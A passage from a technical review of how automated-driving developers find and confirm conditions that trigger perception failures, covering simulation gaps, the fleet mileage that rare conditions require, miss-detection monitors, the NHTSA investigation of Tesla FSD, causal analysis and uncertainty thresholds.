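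The search finds those conditions by running the detector on simulated sensor data, which differ from real recordings. A renderer might draw the low sun as a white disc but leave out the stray light in a real lens. The detector would then find the backlit pedestrian in simulation, giving developers false confidence. If the renderer exaggerated the glare instead, developers would spend time on a weakness that exists only in the simulator. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) argue in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that real-world tests remain essential for perception because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

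*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. It cites evidence that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to a physical vehicle, and that results can differ between simulators as well as between simulation and reality. About three quarters of the studies try to reduce the gap, but only 61 measure it in more than one way, for example by comparing both the sensor data and the vehicle's behaviour. An image can look more realistic without making the detector fail in the same situations as in reality, so Lambertenghi and colleagues want each study to test the specific claim it makes.

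Kim and colleagues avoided the gap by training and testing SqueezeDet on images from the same game. Their error rates therefore apply to a detector used within the game, and don't show whether a detector trained on real images also misses nearby cars.

### Factors the simulator doesn't record

Scenario search is best at finding unexamined combinations of factors, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight. It can also measure the effect of a listed factor when that effect is not yet known, to the extent that the rendering is faithful. It has no systematic way to reach an unlisted factor. Hodge and colleagues use "unknown scenarios" to mean new arrangements of obstacles and tiles. The format they gave the language model allowed nothing else, so the model could not add a glass wall to the room, even if it could have identified glass walls as a possible source of LiDAR errors.

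The SCENIC experiments accidentally included an unlisted factor. In the junction scenario, the game sometimes placed pedestrians close to the camera, although the program contained none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues noticed the pedestrians in the images, but the game provided no data about them, so no rule could mention them. They suspect that the pedestrians weakened the anchor rules for that scenario, which raised the error rate much less than the anchor rules did in the other three scenarios.

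*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* makes this kind of inspection a regular step. The method, from Bosch, represents known conditions and their effects in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities, and uses statistical tests to select scenes for experts to examine. The experts name conditions that may be missing from the network, and the researchers add them and test again. The experts can only name conditions that appear in the scenes they receive, so they would find few new ones in scenes from a simulator built from the original list.

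## What does field data reveal, and how much driving does it take?

A camera on a public road records whatever passes in front of it, including things nobody has built into a simulator. Test vehicles could have filmed electric scooters, for example, before any engineer had listed them as a scenario factor. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis supervised at Bosch, points out that a vehicle's surroundings keep changing and new phenomena may emerge. Developers can therefore never finalize the list of factors or completely rule out unknown conditions.

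The drawback is that most driving is uneventful. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SinD 2.0*, describe near-misses and other dangerous situations as exceedingly rare in ordinary traffic recordings. Their drone footage of six Chinese intersections contains 32,682 "safety-critical events" in 22.8 hours, but they define the term broadly. With some exceptions, such as routine car-following, they count an event when two road users are less than three seconds from a collision or pass through the same point less than three seconds apart. The footage can show a bus hiding a cyclist, but developers need recordings from the vehicle's own sensors to see how low sun affects its camera.

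### How far a fleet has to drive

Suppose a vehicle meets a certain condition r times per kilometre on average, and the encounters are independent. Over d kilometres, the expected number of encounters is λ = r × d, and the chance of having none is e^(−λ). A 95% chance of at least one encounter requires e^(−λ) = 0.05, so λ = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and the distance is about 3/r. For a condition that occurs once per million kilometres, that is about 3 million kilometres.

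One example is rarely enough to recognise a pattern. The HUDD study, for instance, assumed that an engineer would look at five images per cluster. If λ is the expected number of encounters, the chance of four or fewer is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24), which falls to 5% at λ ≈ 9.2. A 95% chance of at least five encounters therefore takes a distance of about 9.2/r, or 9.2 million kilometres if the rate r is one encounter per million kilometres.

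Even then, the detector may have handled all five correctly. If it misses the object in 18% of encounters, as in the invented example of dark clothing at night, the distances are 5.6 times as long. The table is based on a test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 km a day.

| Event wanted, with 95% probability | Distance | Time for the test fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter | 3.0 million km | 5 months |
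| Five encounters | 9.2 million km | 15 months |
| One miss | 16.6 million km | 2.3 years |
| Five misses | 50.9 million km | 7 years |

Customers' cars cover these distances much faster. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator to Tesla, quotes a social media post in which the company claimed that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, the fleet would cover 3 million kilometres in 13 minutes and 50.9 million kilometres in under four hours. The distance makes it likely that some car meets a rare condition, but not that anybody notices the failure, saves the recording and fixes the cause. It therefore doesn't support the post's conclusion that Tesla's driver assistance can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare.

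The formula also assumes that encounters are spread evenly, but many conditions depend on place and season. A fleet that stays in Arizona's desert cities could drive 50 million kilometres without encountering a snow-covered lane marking. Distance counts towards the required 3/r only if the driving has the same mix of roads, weather and times of day as the ODD.

By the same formula, a fleet that drives d kilometres without a certain kind of failure has shown, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 3/d. After three million kilometres without a missed pedestrian, the true rate could still be almost one miss per million kilometres. A software update doesn't change the encounter rate, because the road is the same, but developers must restart the failure count. They can recover part of the old evidence by running the new detector on saved recordings.

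### How often the next failure will have a new cause

Rare conditions become a larger problem when there are many of them. Suppose 1,000 different conditions each occur once per 100 million kilometres. Together they occur once every 100,000 kilometres, which is often enough to matter. After 3 million kilometres, the fleet has met about 30 of them, nearly all just once, and has yet to meet the other 970.

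Developers can estimate the chance that the next failure will come from a condition they have never seen. The *Good–Turing estimate* divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the total number of failures observed. Suppose a team has collected 400 failures and assigned a condition to each. If 24 conditions appear exactly once, the chance that the next failure comes from a new condition is about 24/400, or 6%.

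Of the 400 failures in the collection, 24 have a condition that appears in none of the other 399. For each of those 24, a team that had collected all the other failures would not have seen its condition before. The next failure should therefore have a condition new to the team about 6% of the time.

The standard error of the estimate is about √(n₁(1 − n₁/N) + 2n₂)/N, where n₁ is the number of conditions seen exactly once, n₂ is the number seen exactly twice, and N is the number of failures. If ten conditions appear twice, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the 95% interval is from about 3% to 9%.

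A team that knows its mileage can convert the result into a distance. If the 400 failures came from 20 million kilometres, the fleet fails once every 50,000 kilometres on average and has a failure with a new cause about once every 830,000. This figure can support the argument on residual risk under clause 11 of ISO 21448. However, the estimate counts a harmless flicker the same as a missed child, and the 6% could come from one unseen condition or hundreds.

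Its weakest point is the assignment of conditions. An engineer who treats sun glare and its reflection on a wet road as one condition will count fewer conditions seen only once, and so get a lower estimate, than one who separates them. Clustering can distort the count even more. DBSCAN, the algorithm in SAFE, discards isolated images as noise, so an engineer who counted only its clusters would lose the failures the estimate depends on and conclude that no new causes remain.

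### Noticing a miss when nobody has labelled the images

All of this assumes that the team knows when the detector failed, but nobody can label every image from a fleet to find out. Crashes and hard braking are easy to notice, but when the detector misses a pedestrian on the pavement, usually nothing happens that would reveal the miss. Developers therefore need automatic ways to flag possible misses.

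One sign of a perception error is disagreement between images that should give the same result. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) introduced two early tests for this. The first uses a tracker to predict where an object from earlier frames should be now, and flags a possible miss if the detector reports nothing there. The second, for stereo cameras, transfers each detection from the right image to the left and flags any without a counterpart. A small classifier then uses properties such as the box's position and size to separate real misses from tracking errors.

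The researchers trained everything on images from a computer game and tested it on real street scenes from KITTI. Average precision, which is 1 if every real miss ranks above every false alarm, ranged from 0.87 to 0.94 for the tracking test, depending on the detector. For the stereo test, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. They also mapped flagged misses in Oxford and found several intersections with about twice as many per image as similar intersections nearby. A map like this could help an engineer find a triggering condition tied to a place, such as a street that faces the setting sun.

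The 0.94 measures how well the classifier sorts the flags, not what share of all misses the system finds. With the most accurate detector, the tracking test flagged 1,335 misses on KITTI and the stereo test flagged 1,509, but only 493 were the same. The stereo test therefore found 37% of the misses that the tracking test flagged. If the tests were independent, it would find the same share of all misses, which implies about 4,100 in total. Together, the tests flagged 2,351, so more than 1,700 would remain unflagged. This estimate is rough because false flags inflate the total and the tests are not really independent.

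Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot flag an object that the detector never detects. The tracking test would flag the backlit pedestrian if the detector found them and then lost them for fifteen frames. If glare hid the pedestrian from the moment they stepped off the kerb, the tracker would have nothing to follow. The stereo test would probably fail too, because both cameras face the same sun. The most consistent misses are therefore the least likely to be flagged. Comparing the camera with radar or LiDAR, which glare affects differently, could still reveal the miss.

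Attribution maps can also trigger an alarm. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a network that steers a simulated car. Its monitor computes a map for each frame and reduces it to a single score, such as how much the map has changed since the previous frame. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest score within a second exceeds a limit derived from normal driving in sunshine.

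The car left the road 349 times in the test. Darkness, rain, fog or snow caused about a third of these failures, and networks that the researchers had deliberately made faulty caused the rest. The version based on changes between maps predicted 98% of the failures three seconds ahead, but only 44% of its alarms were correct. *SelfOracle*, an older monitor that detects unusual camera images, predicted 75%, and 27% of its alarms were correct.

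Much of the map-based monitor's advantage came from tests on the faulty networks, which failed on ordinary sunny roads where the images showed no sign of trouble. In the milder tests with rain, fog or snow, it predicted 94% of failures and SelfOracle predicted 93%. For these triggering conditions, the maps mainly reduced false alarms. Stocco and colleagues still set the limit so that 5% of normal driving would exceed it, which amounts to about 180 false alarms an hour. A fleet would need a much stricter limit, and the published results don't show how many failures the monitor would then catch. The method also needs an output to explain. A steering network always produces one, but a detector may produce none for a pedestrian it misses.

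The monitor in *LFA* avoids this problem by scoring the whole frame. It uses the detector's internal features at four depths to predict whether the frame contains at least one missed object, even one the detector never found in any frame. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a frame with a miss scores higher than a frame without one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector and dataset | AUROC | Frames with a miss that the monitor overlooked |
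|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.91 | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.84 | 19.9% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.72 | 3.1% |

The last row looks best in one column and worst in the other because the monitor flagged so many frames. The monitor's reported F1 score implies that about 31% of the flagged frames contained no miss. For DETR on KITTI, a simpler monitor that used only the last layer failed to flag 6.0% of the frames with a miss, compared with 21.0% for LFA. Some false alarms were still useful because the detector had correctly found distant vehicles that the annotators had left out.

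LFA learns from labelled misses, and its training and test images come from the same datasets, so the experiments don't show whether it would detect a miss caused by a condition absent from its training data. This gap limits every later step, because engineers can't cluster or explain an error until something flags it.

### Scenes that the known conditions do not account for

Among the failures that a team does collect, most will have familiar causes, such as a parked van in front of the pedestrian. The Bayesian network in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* sets these aside, so that experts see only the rest. The researchers tested the method on recordings from a car with four LiDAR sensors, mostly on European motorways. It works as follows:

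1. Experts draw the network as a diagram in which arrows connect conditions to their effects. Here, weather affects the road surface and the light, and both affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (an object partly outside the field of view) affect whether the detector misses a vehicle.
2. A program uses 80% of the data to calculate the probability of each outcome. For example, it divides the number of missed vehicles that were largely hidden by the number of all largely hidden vehicles.
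3. For each vehicle in the other 20%, it looks up how probable the actual outcome was. The p-value is the share of training examples with an outcome at least as improbable.
4. It selects a scene if more than 5% of the vehicles in it have a p-value of 5% or less.
5. Experts look at the selected scenes and either put the result down to chance or propose a condition that the diagram lacks.
6. The researchers add the condition, recalculate the probabilities and select scenes again. If the program now selects fewer, the new diagram accounts for more of what happened.

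Suppose misses of fully visible vehicles, together with all rarer outcomes, make up 3% of the training data, so each such miss has a p-value of about 3%. A scene with 20 vehicles should contain about one outcome below the 5% limit by chance. If the detector misses three fully visible vehicles in that scene, the scene goes to the experts. If the three missed vehicles are largely hidden, the scene may not go to the experts, because those misses are already likely according to the diagram.

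The program selected 3.7% of the test scenes on average, few enough to inspect by hand. In the run that the experts examined for missed vehicles, they found a possible new triggering condition in 33 of 62 scenes. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and vehicle status (parked, stopped or moving) 11 times. Less obvious proposals included cars loaded on a trailer (5), lanes at a different height (3) and construction (2). Eight mentions concerned wrong labels, which are flaws in the data rather than triggering conditions.

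The researchers retested three of the proposals and also tried removing truncation from the diagram.

| Change to the diagram | Outcome tested | Change in scenes selected | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | missed vehicle | −24.5% | accepted |
| Add traffic density | occlusion | −49.5% | accepted |
| Add traffic density | reflection | +7.8% | rejected |
| Add motorway or urban road | missed vehicle | −4.2% | inconclusive |
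| Add parked, stopped or moving | missed vehicle | +29.0% | rejected |
| Remove truncation | missed vehicle | +0.5% | inconclusive |

The rejections matter as much as the acceptances, because they show that adding a plausible condition doesn't automatically improve the result. The result for road type was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from urban roads. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the whole dataset at around 20,000 instances.)

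Traffic density was new to the diagram, but the researchers' introduction already names it as a possible influence on LiDAR. Cars on a trailer come much closer to being an unlisted factor. A detector trained on vehicles standing on the road could plausibly fail on one carried two metres above it. The researchers couldn't retest this proposal because the data had no label for it. Unlisted factors will almost always lack labels, so someone has to go back through the recordings and add them.

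Unlike the simulator-based searches, the method allowed people to propose conditions outside the original list after looking at real scenes. But it relied on labelled recordings to identify the vehicles the detector had missed. It may also overlook a rare condition that appears in both parts of the data, because the program can treat the resulting failures as normal. The researchers also note that traffic density might only be a proxy for some third factor that causes the misses.

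### Glare, dust and nine crashes

The operation phase, covered by clause 13 of ISO 21448, produces more evidence than any test fleet can. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published one of the most detailed accounts of this evidence in its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that a person must supervise. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also introduced software that is meant to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

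NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By the time it closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, the number of crashes had risen to nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. These conditions included glare and airborne obscurants such as dust and fog. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

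The crashes exposed an insufficiency in the monitoring software, which the driver relied on for a warning. Glare itself was already a well-known triggering condition. If the software doesn't detect that the cameras are impaired, it also can't flag the recording for engineers, so the crash is their first sign of the problem.

Evidence of this kind arrives slowly even when the distances driven are very large. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitoring software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

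The investigation is now at the engineering analysis stage. NHTSA (2026) says it is focusing on whether the system can detect the deterioration and alert the driver early enough to respond. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and that this stage typically precedes a recall.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla the letter that quotes the post about fleet mileage and set a deadline of 12 August. Several of its questions resemble those in a SOTIF analysis. NHTSA asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training, validation and test data contained. The answers could help show whether Tesla had too few examples, or had enough and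 the software still performed poorly.

In the letter, NHTSA also requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would allow it to calculate a crash rate for FSD. It doesn't request the mileage driven in glare or fog, and without that figure nobody can tell how much these conditions raise the rate.

Researchers outside the company have even less data. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson described three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's two driver assistance systems was reportedly in use (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Federal records on such crashes contain redactions, so the public can count the crashes but may not be able to learn what was in front of the cameras beforehand.

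## How is a candidate condition confirmed?

Clusters, slices, concept rankings and crash reports identify conditions that are common among failures, but such a condition may not cause any of them. Attribution maps alone aren't enough to determine whether it does, as Kolb found for road images. To confirm a candidate, engineers have to show that it makes the detector fail, and then that this failure makes the vehicle behave dangerously.

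Suppose engineers test a detector on 2,000 pedestrians, half of them in glare. The numbers are invented.

| | Far | Near | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 160 of 800 missed (20%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |
| No glare | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

In this example, the detector misses pedestrians more than twice as often in glare, but the difference comes from distance. At equal distance, the miss rates with and without glare are identical, so glare itself has no effect. Low sun mostly reaches the camera on long, straight roads, where pedestrians come into view far away, while in narrow streets buildings block the sun and pedestrians appear close to the car. A significance test would not reveal this, because the overall gap of 9 percentage points is about six times its standard error and chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

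The type of road is a *confounder*, meaning it influences both the candidate condition and the outcome. It affects glare directly and the miss rate through distance. The engineers can correct for this by giving both groups the same mix of distances. With half the pedestrians far and half near, the miss rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, with or without glare.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. If glare raised the miss rate to 30% for far pedestrians and 10% for near ones, but 800 of the 1,000 pedestrians in glare were near, the overall miss rate in glare would be 14%. With 800 of the 1,000 pedestrians without glare far away, their overall rate would be 17%, and glare would look harmless. Correcting for every available factor does not solve the problem, because glare may cause misses by lowering a pedestrian's contrast. Comparing pedestrians with equal contrast would then remove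 the effect the engineers are looking for.

### Estimating the effect of a condition

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has a method for deciding what to correct for. Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, describes it as follows:

1. Choose a candidate condition and a measure of danger, such as how hard the car has to brake to avoid a collision.
2. Draw a causal graph, in which arrows run from each factor to whatever it influences.
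3. Describe the traffic situation in which the graph is meant to hold.
4. Work out from the graph which factors the data must contain.
5. Collect the data on test drives with the driving system active, or generate them in simulation.
6. Estimate the probabilities in the graph and calculate the effect.

The calculation distinguishes observing a condition from imposing it. In the invented example, the miss rate among pedestrians observed in glare is 17%. If glare fell on all pedestrians, the miss rate, written P(miss | do(glare)), would be 12.5%. This rate is the sum over distances of P(miss | glare, distance) × P(distance). The *average causal effect* is the expected outcome with the condition imposed minus the expected outcome with it absent. In this example, the effect is zero.

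The graph is needed because intuition is a poor guide to which factors to correct for. In Neurohr's example graph, one factor influences both the condition and the outcome, but correcting for that factor alone gives the wrong answer. In an invented case with the same problem, the road a test car takes affects both glare and misses. The time of day affects glare and the choice of road. The day of the week affects the choice of road and how crowded the pavements are. Crowded pavements lead to misses.

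Suppose the car takes the school road at all hours on weekdays but only in the late afternoon at weekends. Every noon drive there is then on a crowded weekday, while the drives in low sun include quiet weekends. Comparing drives only within the school road would therefore make glare look less harmful than it is. Correcting for the time of day as well, or for the day of the week, removes this bias.

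Engineers can use road data only if the vehicle measures the factors in the graph and recognises the traffic situation so that it can start recording, and if there is enough data to estimate the probabilities. To estimate a single effect, they need to measure only a set of factors that removes the confounding. But three factors with four values each make 64 groups, so 1,000 pedestrians in glare would average only about 16 per group. The graph also contains only factors that somebody thought of. If engineers can switch the condition on and off at random, as in a simulator, they remove its link even with factors that nobody listed.

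Neurohr tested the method in the CARLA simulator. A car with a front camera and the YOLOv4 detector drives straight through a three-armed junction at 25 to 60 km/h, and a cyclist turns left across its path without giving way. Up to seven parked cars may hide the cyclist. The 900 runs used random combinations of speeds, positions, parked cars and weather. The table shows the effects on how much braking the car needed.

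| Condition | Compared with | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist hidden | not hidden | +2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Low light | high light | +0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| Low light | medium light | +0.41 m/s² | 1.14 |
| Heavy rain | little rain | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

The difference and the ratio for hidden cyclists together imply that the required braking rose from about 2.5 to 4.5 m/s². Rain had practically no effect because, as Neurohr explains, CARLA doesn't model it in a way that could matter here. An engineer who took the estimate at face value would remove heavy rain from the list of candidate conditions, but even a flawless calculation may hold only for the simulator.

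No camera can see a cyclist behind a parked car, so part of the largest effect, 2.01 m/s², would remain with a perfect detector. The effect is therefore not evidence of a weakness in YOLOv4. Repeating the runs with the simulator supplying the cyclist's position whenever the cyclist is visible would separate the detector's contribution from that of the occlusion. Low light is the better candidate for a functional insufficiency of perception, since it doesn't hide the cyclist. The slides give no confidence intervals for either effect.

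The method measures the effect of a given candidate but doesn't find candidates. Neurohr leaves the question of which methods are available for finding them for discussion.

### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, apply a theory of what caused a specific past event to single failures, which an average over 900 runs can't explain. They take a simulated car that crashed on a track with obstacles, remove some of the obstacles and run the simulation again, treating the car's neural network as a black box.

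Their paper from June 2026 looks for *sufficient explanations*, which are sets of obstacles that reproduce the crash when all the others are removed, and from which no obstacle can be dropped. In October, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) added *necessary explanations*, which are sets of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome, again with no unneeded obstacles. Engineers can use sufficient explanations to reproduce a failure and necessary ones to find what has to change to avoid it.

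The two can give different answers when applied to glare and partial occlusion. Suppose two detectors both miss a pedestrian who stands in glare, half hidden by a van. Engineers rerun the scene once without the glare and once without the occlusion.

| Glare | Van | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | misses | misses |
| yes | no | detects | misses |
| no | yes | detects | misses |
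| no | no | detects | detects |

Detector A fails only when glare and the van are both present. The two together are its one sufficient explanation, but each is a necessary explanation on its own, because removing either one avoids the miss. For detector B, either condition is a sufficient explanation on its own, and the only necessary explanation is the two together, because both must be removed to avoid the miss.

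An engineer who removes glare from the failing scene would wrongly rule it out as a triggering condition for detector B, which would still miss the pedestrian behind the van. Adding glare to an otherwise easy scene would lead the engineer to wrongly rule it out for detector A. Making detector A robust to glare would prevent this miss, but detector B would also have to cope with the van.

In a similar example from Yaacov and colleagues, a car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent this crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does.

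The failure must also stay the same for a rerun to count. Elimelech and colleagues show a case in which the car still crashes after they remove an obstacle, but in a different place. They therefore treat two crashes as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. This is a problem for necessary explanations, because a crash into a different obstacle counts as a changed outcome. Engineers who want to avoid harm have to check that the altered scene is free of any failure, since the car might detect the pedestrian once the glare is removed but then hit a cyclist.

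The number of runs needed to check every combination of conditions grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten conditions. Both papers therefore remove random sets of obstacles in trial runs and keep each set whose removal changed the outcome, unless it contains a smaller set that also did. An obstacle's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set it belongs to, or zero if it belongs to none. The search then tries the obstacles with the highest scores first. Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 32 crashes. The table gives medians, with 200 trial runs for the guided search.

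| Obstacles | Size of explanation | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search found explanations of the same median size as the exhaustive search, but it saved work only when there were 12 or more obstacles. For a candidate condition with two or three parts, trying every combination is simpler and takes less work.

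Yaacov and colleagues searched for necessary explanations in scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles, using two simulators. They excluded the obstacle that the car hit, because removing it would trivially prevent the crash. The guided search needed 5% to 78% fewer runs than the exhaustive search, and the reduction was smaller in MetaDrive, the more detailed simulator.

They then used the explanations to generate the closest similar scene in which the original crash doesn't happen. In the simpler simulator, LiteRacer, this method and random changes both avoided the crash in 100% of cases. The explanations produced scenes closer to the original than random changes did in every setting, which makes it easier to see what mattered. In MetaDrive, the method also succeeded more often than random changes or an earlier method, DeCaF.

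Neither study varied the light. The framework treats settings that affect the whole scene, such as the shape of the track, as a fixed background and explains only separate elements. To include glare, engineers would have to define a version of the scene without it, for example under an overcast sky. Both studies also assume that the same scene always produces the same result. For a detector that misses a pedestrian in 18% of similar images, engineers would need many runs per combination.

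### From missed frames to a collision

A confirmed perception error may not lead to a hazardous event, because a tracker or another sensor may compensate for it. To find out how many missed frames a vehicle can tolerate, Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), which extends the causal chain of ISO 21448 with errors that unfold over time. Their analysis starts from the collision and works back through the planner and the tracker to the detector.

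In their worked example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle. It normally brakes gently, at 1 m/s², but can brake at up to 8 m/s². At speed v and distance d, stopping s metres short of the obstacle requires a deceleration of v² / (2(d − s)). When the planner loses sight of the vehicle, the car stops braking and may speed up, so it has to brake harder later. The table shows the worst possible outcome for each total time without braking. The injury classes, taken from ISO 26262, run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).

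| Total time without braking | Highest impact speed | Worst injury class |
|---|---|---|
| under 1.97 s | no collision | none |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 km/h | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 28 km/h | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 37 km/h | S2 |
| over 3.57 s | 54 km/h | S3 |

The normal approach lasts 15 seconds, or 150 frames at ten per second. Fewer than 19 missed frames cannot cause a collision, whatever their order. Nineteen or more may or may not cause one, because the limits are deliberately cautious. In one simulated approach, two gaps totaling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s (22 km/h), far below the worst case. A single gap of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment had the same result.

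The figure of 19 frames applies only to this approach. If a pedestrian stepped out 30 metres ahead of the same car, full braking would take about 14 metres, leaving 16 metres. Even with no delay in the brakes, the car could miss only about ten frames and still stop in time.

The tracker keeps reporting an object for a few frames after the detector loses it. If it bridges up to five consecutive missed frames, 30 isolated misses never reach the planner, but 30 consecutive misses leave the planner without the object for 25 frames, which is long enough for a collision. In the model, the tracker can reduce the number of missed frames but never adds any, so a limit on the detector's misses is always conservative.

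An average miss rate is a poor measure of danger because danger also depends on how the misses are distributed across approaches. Suppose a detector misses the vehicle in 5% of all frames. If the misses are independent, it will miss 19 or more of 150 frames in about one in 5,000 approaches. If it instead misses every frame in one of every 20 approaches and none in the others, the average is still 5%, but one in 20 approaches can end in a collision. A triggering condition such as low sun persists from frame to frame, so it tends to produce misses concentrated in the same approach.

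The backward analysis stops at the neural network, because nobody can calculate which images would produce 19 misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose to estimate that probability by testing each combination of conditions, then multiply it by how often the combination occurs. If a car approaches a stopped vehicle in low sun once every 2,000 km, and the detector loses 19 or more frames in 1% of these approaches, a dangerous sequence occurs once every 200,000 km on average. (These figures are invented.)

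How often a condition causes failures also doesn't always match how severe they are. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation, by applying eight disturbances, including noise, fog and darkening, to 1,996 real driving clips. At stop signals, the average path error stayed within 15% of normal up to noise level 70, the highest tested, but for lane keeping it stayed within that range only up to level 50.

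Stop signals nevertheless had more severe failures. Among the cases where the disturbance changed the model's explanation, 11.8% of those at stop signals fell into the two groups with the largest path changes, compared with 2.9% for keeping in lane. The difference in noise tolerance is uncertain, since the limit for stop signals was 70 in only 56% of the resampled data sets. Severity here means how far the path moved, and the study has no data on collisions. Still, a safety engineer needs to know noise tolerance and severity separately, and a single score for each condition would have combined them.

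### Does a target still hold under a new condition?

Developers often give a detector a performance target, such as a maximum share of wrong detections. A detector that meets its target in clear weather may fail to meet it in rain. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (October 2026) propose a test for this and apply it to LiDAR car detectors.

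Each detector consists of four separately trained networks. A box has high uncertainty if the networks disagree about it or have little confidence in it, and the system rejects boxes whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The target is a maximum share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung choose the threshold on data from one condition, apply it unchanged to a second, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the second condition. If the limit is 10%, an interval from 4% to 9% means the target is met, one from 12% to 20% means it is not, and one from 7% to 14% is inconclusive.

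| Outcome | Measure that follows |
|---|---|
| Met | Use the threshold under the new condition, provided that enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not met | Choose a new threshold for the condition or one that works for several; otherwise restrict the function or the ODD, or add a safeguard in tracking, sensor fusion or planning |
| Not determined | Record more independent drives and treat the condition as unverified until then |

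(If no threshold meets the target even under the original condition, there is nothing to transfer. The developers then need more data or a different limit.)

A separate threshold for rain only works if the vehicle can recognise rain while driving. A single threshold for all conditions avoids this requirement, but it may reject more correct detections in good conditions.

Patel and Jung ran 240 tests on the public datasets KITTI and nuScenes, changing the distance, the weather or the dataset. When they counted each frame as independent evidence, 168 tests gave a definite answer. For example, they chose one threshold in clear weather to keep the share of wrong detections within 10%. The share was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain, which exceeded the limit. AUROC, a common measure of how well uncertainty separates wrong from correct detections, did not reveal this failure, since it was 0.844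 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain.

Frames from the same recording are not independent. Consecutive annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show nearly the same scene, so 40 frames from one 20-second recording are much weaker evidence than 40 frames from separate drives. When Patel and Jung counted each recording once, only 5 of the 240 tests were conclusive. All five results were "met", and only at the loose limit of 10%.

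The shortage arises for the same reason that a fleet needs so many failure-free kilometres. To show that less than a fraction α of recordings contains a failure, with an error probability of δ, engineers need at least n = ln δ / ln(1 − α) independent recordings. For α = 1%, they need 299 recordings to choose a threshold (δ = 5%) and another 368 to test it (δ = 2.5%), even if none contains a wrong detection. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. For most triggering conditions, the expected outcome with public data is therefore "not determined".

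A threshold can also meet its target and still be useless because it rejects most correct detections. At the 1% limit, the transferred thresholds that passed the frame-by-frame test accepted at most 29% of correct detections. The planner never receives the cars in the rejected detections, so Patel and Jung call for a second target on missed objects. The same test could check this second target, which is the one that matters for the backlit pedestrian.

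A "not met" result doesn't identify a cause either. The rainy recordings also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may be confounded with both. Patel and Jung acknowledge this. The test is still valid because it checks whether the target holds on such drives. Attributing the failure to rain would require a comparison like DLR's.

### What to record

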